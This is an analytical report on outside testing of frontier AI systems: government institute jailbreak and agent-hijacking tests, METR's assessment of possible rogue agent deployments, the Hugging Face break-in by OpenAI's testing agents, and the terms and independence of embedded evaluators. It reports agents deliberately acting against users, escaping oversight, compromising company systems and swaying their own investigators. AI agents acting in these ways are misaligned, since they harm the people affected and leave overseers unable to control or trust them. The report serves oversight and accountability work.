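CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer to do tasks for its user, and found two security vulnerabilities. At first its team thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about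 it.

This is good evidence that an institute can find a serious flaw that a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked. It attacked the product after release, so for some period customers were using it with both vulnerabilities.

UK AISI's project began in May 2025, before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biology. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let the institute read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off individual protections so the team could attack the others separately. This access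 went beyond AL1 in some respects but didn't include the internal calculations that define AL3.

The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or correct how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain parts of its classifiers. One group of problems let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this.

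By the end of testing, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute, so its testers could continue after warnings that might have got an ordinary user banned. The remaining weakness was therefore probably harder to exploit in practice than in the test, provided that the monitoring system detects those warnings and attackers don't just open new accounts.

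The UK AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, publicly welcomed the companies' accounts and directed readers to them. This partly confirms the accounts, but it doesn't replace separate reports with the institutes' own evidence. The findings are credible because companies have little reason to invent flaws in their products. But OpenAI chose which findings to describe, and readers can't tell how many of the problems the institutes raised the company didn't fix.

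In December 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized a joint test by the US and UK institutes and linked to a longer technical report. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had since stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

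By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

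Some of AP's sources fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings. Others think the center could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen, because a test report may have more influence inside the government and still never be released outside it. Unless results are published, outsiders can't tell which of these is happening.

### Has a test delayed a release?

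The US government interfered with two major releases in June 2026. The public accounts do not give a pre-deployment test as the reason in either case.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government used its export control powers to order the company to block access for all foreign nationals. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

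Anthropic worked with CAISI and the Commerce Department on the repair, a new classifier that detects the reported attack and sends the request to an older model instead. Anthropic claims this blocks the attack in more than 99% of test cases. Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, the company also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards.

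Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted. It said that the attack exposed only routine defensive work and that several competing models could find the same software flaws. It added that companies could hardly release frontier models if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal. UK AISI's experience with OpenAI supports this last point, since the institute was still finding attacks after months of repairs. A sensible rule would consider how much an attack lets someone do, as well as whether it works.

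In the second case, OpenAI delayed a full release. On June 26, it said it was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* connects the request to national security concerns but mentions no specific test result. A test could still have played a part, since officials may have seen results they didn't publish. OpenAI released the model on July 9, after more testing and meetings with officials, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to unveil GPT 5.6 on July 9* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

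Earlier that month, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a more regular process. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies were to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the benchmark as due by August 1. Developers can volunteer a model for assessment. If it scores above a secret threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. The 30-day limit is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code.

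The order rules out making this a compulsory license, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But the Fable 5 case suggests that a developer who declines a voluntary test still has reason to worry about what the government might do after launch.

The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centers check the assessments. These centers don't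 depend on developers for money, and they could use their secure facilities to review classified tests without making them public.

### What happens outside the test

A pre-deployment test takes place before a model's public release, but often after the developer's own staff have started using it. They may have spent weeks writing code with it or given it access to company systems. If the model damages those systems or an employee misuses it during that time, a test scheduled around the public release comes too late. Outside evaluators would need access earlier, perhaps by working inside the company.

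The model may also change during a test. Charnock and colleagues point out that over 20 days, the developer may alter it so much that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the one customers get. A longer test therefore gives better evidence, but about a version that may differ more from the final one. Developers can partly solve this by sending updated versions during the test and saying exactly what changed. Later updates need their own tests. CAISI's agreements cover assessment after release, and UK AISI's work with OpenAI continued across two launches, so neither institute has to rely on a single test.

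A model's behavior is harder to predict when customers connect it to their own email, files and payment systems. The ChatGPT Agent attack, for example, combined ordinary software flaws with an agent that reads untrusted material, so asking the model dangerous questions would never have revealed it. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Tests of agents can miss harm that happens during the test itself. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check whether the final booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch it, an evaluator has to look at every step, which may mean reading thousands of actions for a long task.

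## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

In early 2026, METR assessed companies instead of single models to try to cover the period before release, when only a developer's own staff use a model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

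### Four companies, one risk report

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

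METR mainly wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

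Inside information clearly helped METR. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and companies had reported some of these to METR privately. METR also learned enough about the design of the companies' best models to conclude that none could reason at length without writing the reasoning down, which reading the chain of thought can't establish by itself. METR still had to take some things on trust, such as the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

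In separate projects, METR staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI to test the systems that monitor the companies' own agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

METR says the risk report pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". One reason it gives is that any company could have left silently at any point before approving the use of its information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so a report on these terms may cover the companies with the least alarming results.

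The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR lists these omissions among the effects of this dependence, though most editors would cut such claims anyway.

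No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

These pressures all push toward a report more favorable to the companies. They do little to weaken the finding that a small rogue deployment was plausible, because the companies are unlikely to have lobbied for it. METR also stands by its reassuring finding, that the agents couldn't have made such a deployment robust, but that one deserves more caution.

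### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the company Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what had happened, and they published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an AI safety nonprofit. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and worked with METR under contract.

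OpenAI set the terms of the investigators' access, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could read the agents' logs only in the company's San Francisco offices, and OpenAI first invited them for two days, starting on July 29. They returned twice to pursue unanswered questions, for a total of six days. A Reuters story in The Indian Express reports that they had pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned about the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. Their report would have missed this if they had left after two days, as first planned.

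OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 transcripts, which the investigators called extremely long. If one person needed two hours to read a transcript properly, three people working twelve-hour days would get through 108 in six days, or about a tenth. The investigators stayed until ten each night, but say that a manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Greenblatt complained that the agents' analyses often missed key details, or were wrong or overconfident. A human can catch many wrong or overconfident claims by checking them against the transcripts they came from, but omissions are harder to notice.

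More worryingly, Wijk said the agents doing the analysis were "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. This biases errors toward the rogue agents' own account of what they were doing. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change in future investigations.

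The investigation's scope was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13, though the investigators' report gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. The incident lasted about two months. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of it and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth, so the public has mainly the company's account of the rest.

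OpenAI redacted non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from the company. They say they lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they say they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to support later investigations better.

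In late July, METR had proposed that independent researchers lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Investigators should find out why the agents behaved as they did, and the cause may be what their training rewarded. In six days, investigators can establish much of what happened, but they probably can't trace the behavior back through training.

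### What the companies wanted to control

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies on a continuing basis. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

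The negotiations went less smoothly. Reuters' unnamed sources said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would be awkward for METR, which had just compared evidence from four companies.

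The fear of leaks has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group within METR.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so better security won't resolve the conflict between protecting secrets and publishing findings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new training method makes a model more likely to hide what it is doing. The method may be the company's most valuable secret, but if the company redacts it, readers have to take the evaluator's conclusion on trust.

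Anthropic told Reuters that the report of strict editorial control didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

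At least one of OpenAI's recent agreements had been stricter than that. For the test of its monitoring systems in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organizations could not independently disclose the redactions. They couldn't confirm the company's statement that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, because they hadn't checked. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

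More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions. These include independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while the talks continued, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

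OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal story in which people familiar with the matter say the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said publicly that they had mishandled sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement, in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, and gave no details of the breach.

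Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

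The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it won't publish for privacy reasons, and the three may be correct that the stated reason was a pretext. Either way, the remaining staff now have reason to be careful with outsiders, particularly if they don't know what the three did wrong. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Embedded evaluators depend on staff to tell them things they didn't know to ask about, so a clear written rule about what staff may share would help.

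Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI didn't break off relations, since METR was one of the four organizations it signed up in November, but whether it pulled back depends on the terms of that agreement.

### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

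Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

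METR is in the third tier, and six of its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but in October it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early, with more limited access.

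OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will each assess a particular part of its safety work. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its work is mainly intended for the company's own researchers. OpenAI says the four organizations' work also supports its commitments under the White House accord.

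The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the four OpenAI pilots. The Anthropic terms come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. For OpenAI, the newsletter thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote the announcements, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds details about contact with staff.

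| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a monitoring assessment is under discussion | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | Model internals during training |
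| Length | Not stated | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not stated |
| Documents and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Saved versions of the model, and test and monitoring records, from that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
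| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | None mentioned | Pre-approved researchers | None mentioned |
| Internal messaging | Not specified | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can question redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
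| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | After redaction | After redaction; nothing about internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on, after redaction |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous here, but "employee-level" overstates them a little because METR doesn't get access to model architecture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* depended on knowing that the companies' best models couldn't reason at length without writing it down. If Anthropic later built a model that could, METR might find out only if the company chose to tell it. The tiers may also discourage criticism from evaluators with the least access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason to write a review the company finds acceptable.

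Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the way regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and processes that have been scrutinized for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigators' experience supports him. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks.

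METR says its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In late November, the newest publication METR listed was a November 5 review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The list had no broader assessment from the embedded team, so Anthropic's promise not to veto such a report was still largely untested.

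### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from talks with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in the spring. Apollo looks for the records. If it finds them, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If it can't find them, it asks OpenAI to attest that the engineer is right. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers that it did and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

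The rule has a sensible reason, since employees can be wrong and a published rumor can do real damage. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer. But readers would learn only that a gap exists, not whether it concerned a small misunderstanding or two weeks without monitoring. An engineer with something embarrassing to report may also never start a conversation, because OpenAI has to know about substantive conversations with anyone it hasn't approved in advance.

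### Is this what Altman promised?

Many AI safety researchers say outside assessors do not have enough access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge.

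Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

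OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

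The critics are right if "employee-like" is taken in its plain meaning. An ordinary employee doesn't need a list of approved colleagues and can usually read old messages to find out why a team made a decision.

The pilots could still produce good evidence on the questions they cover. Apollo has six people for four months, or about 500 working days if they all work full time, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Within the training run it is studying, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

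The pilots will probably be weakest at examining how OpenAI makes decisions. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If a vice president waived a required test before a release, Apollo might find the missing result while looking for something else, but nobody is assigned to look for it. The planned second stage of Transluce's work comes closest to such a check, because it should include information on how test results affect the decision to release a model.

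## Who pays the evaluators, and who checks their work?

When an AI developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to please the developer, because it wants the next contract. This can bias the evaluation even if nobody asks for a false report. If strict evaluators lose clients to lenient ones, the lenient ones will end up doing most of the evaluations.

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids this problem, but it still needs access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy. An accounting firm that offends one client in fifty loses about a fiftieth of its business, while an evaluator that offends one of the four or five leading AI developers loses access to a large part of the field. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

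### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from environmental regulation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and send a report to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

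The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed a private audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

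Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

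Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) less pollution than the comparison group. This result is less certain than the one about false reports because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

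Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit. But for readings above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

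The trial can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor for a better report if there were no repeat checks, and auditors known to be lenient would still win more business if they weren't randomly assigned.

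### Would it work for AI?

The conflict of interest also arises outside cheap factory audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

But AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings. In the pathogen example, a second team could rerun the evaluator's 300 failed attempts on a saved copy of the model and score the answers again. This would expose invented or careless results, but it wouldn't show whether the evaluator should have tried a cleverer attack. An evaluator that wants to please a developer can also stop testing early or describe a worrying result in mild words, without inventing anything.

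Gujarat's regulator could also close plants, and the plants that cleaned up were those that faced the greatest threat from the regulator. If nobody acts on poor evaluation results, changing how evaluators are paid may make their reports more accurate without making models safer.

Random assignment is also harder with a handful of developers and a few specialized evaluators. A random draw might send a biology review to a team that studies scheming. The main thing is to keep the developer from choosing, so an independent body could match evaluators to tasks by skill instead. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when a client's business takes a lot of work to learn, as an AI developer's certainly does.

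Gujarat already had certification, limits on clients and a three-year rotation rule for auditors before the trial, but false reporting was still common. The clearest lesson for AI may be that a government needs more than these rules to keep AI auditors honest.

### Where the money comes from now

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times the yearly budget of the US government's testing center. METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees.

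METR's free use of the companies' models is still a kind of payment. METR could partly remove this tie by buying access to public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones, which aren't for sale. Requiring companies to give evaluators free access would help more, because the access would no longer be a favor. The EU's Code of Practice moves in this direction. According to Fortune (2026), it says that developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing.

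METR also has personal ties to the companies. NPR reports that it works out of Constellation, a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that addresses only part of this criticism because it doesn't address friendships or ties to investors.

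METR's team embedded at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may also make the team somewhat more independent of colleagues who need Anthropic's cooperation.

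Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic, the company it examines. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it told AFP that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. They already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That partnership promotes business use of Anthropic's tools.

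If Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, found that Claude was unsafe to connect to a company's financial systems, publishing the finding could cost another part of Accenture some sales. Separate teams would reduce the pressure on Faculty's staff, but Accenture would still earn money from both the evaluations and the sales. But Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it can probably afford to lose Anthropic's fees. It also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

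OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that might get another such offer has a reason to impress the potential buyer.

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the conflict of interest this creates. In a longer version of the post, Maini gives the example of the data company Scale AI and argues that bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith. The company's test questions may resemble the ones it sold for training, which would inflate the scores of its customers' models.

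### What the evaluators' letter asks for

The open letter on embedded evaluators appeared on September 18, the same day that Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. More than 100 AI researchers had signed it by then. The letter says evaluators must be "meaningfully independent", and AFP quotes three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them.
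- The evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, unless "significant" has an unusual meaning. Anthropic later set its own criteria, which Clubic summarizes as holding no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet these more easily, because a firm can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

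The condition on payment is weaker than it sounds, because it lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That is already OpenAI's stated policy. An evaluator paid a flat fee can still hope for a second contract, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat. The letter's demand for protection from retaliation is meant to address this, but a promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce. A developer can switch evaluators after a harsh report without giving a reason, which makes retaliation hard to prove.

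### Remedies, and what they cost

A central fund for AI evaluation would be the closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Philanthropic donations could supplement the fund.

Such a fund would cost very little compared with what developers spend on computing, even if it paid for continuous work inside the companies. Three basic AAL-1 audits a year at each of five developers would cost $9 million at the highest estimate, and continuous work would cost several times more. Getting developers to give up the choice of evaluator would be harder than raising the money. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice could stop paying, or pay and refuse access. The fund would therefore need either a law behind it or contracts that are hard to leave.

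Taxpayers could pay evaluators instead, which would make them financially independent of the companies but expose them to political pressure. The US testing center's small budget and its silence since the summer show how public funding can go wrong.

Banning evaluators from doing other business with the developers they evaluate would remove a clear conflict of interest. US law already restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the public companies they audit. In AI, however, a ban would exclude some of the few firms large enough to supply hundreds of evaluators quickly. A partial ban might be reasonable at first, such as one that stops a firm from evaluating any model it also sells or helps customers install.

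Rotation is meant to stop an evaluator from becoming too comfortable, but the new evaluator lacks the old one's knowledge. If a new team had replaced the Hugging Face investigators partway through, it would have had to start again. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002, but it was not adopted. With so few AI evaluators, a developer would also soon return to its first one. Rotating individual staff every few years would preserve more knowledge.

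Accreditation would help outsiders tell capable evaluators from bad ones. The European Commission has been building a network of model evaluators and might use it to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Readers can at least see who is available from a public list, such as California's registry of AI auditors. But accreditation certifies skill, and Gujarat's auditors, who had the required degrees, mostly lacked a reason to be accurate. Accreditation can also protect established firms from competition if the entry requirements are expensive.

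Publishing methods is a cheaper way to let others check an evaluator's work. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard for disclosing working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public knows that SecureBio had only four days with Astra because SecureBio disclosed it under this standard. On its page *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which risks it covers. An international network of government institutes has published advice for newcomers on running automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026), though it deals mainly with existing tests.

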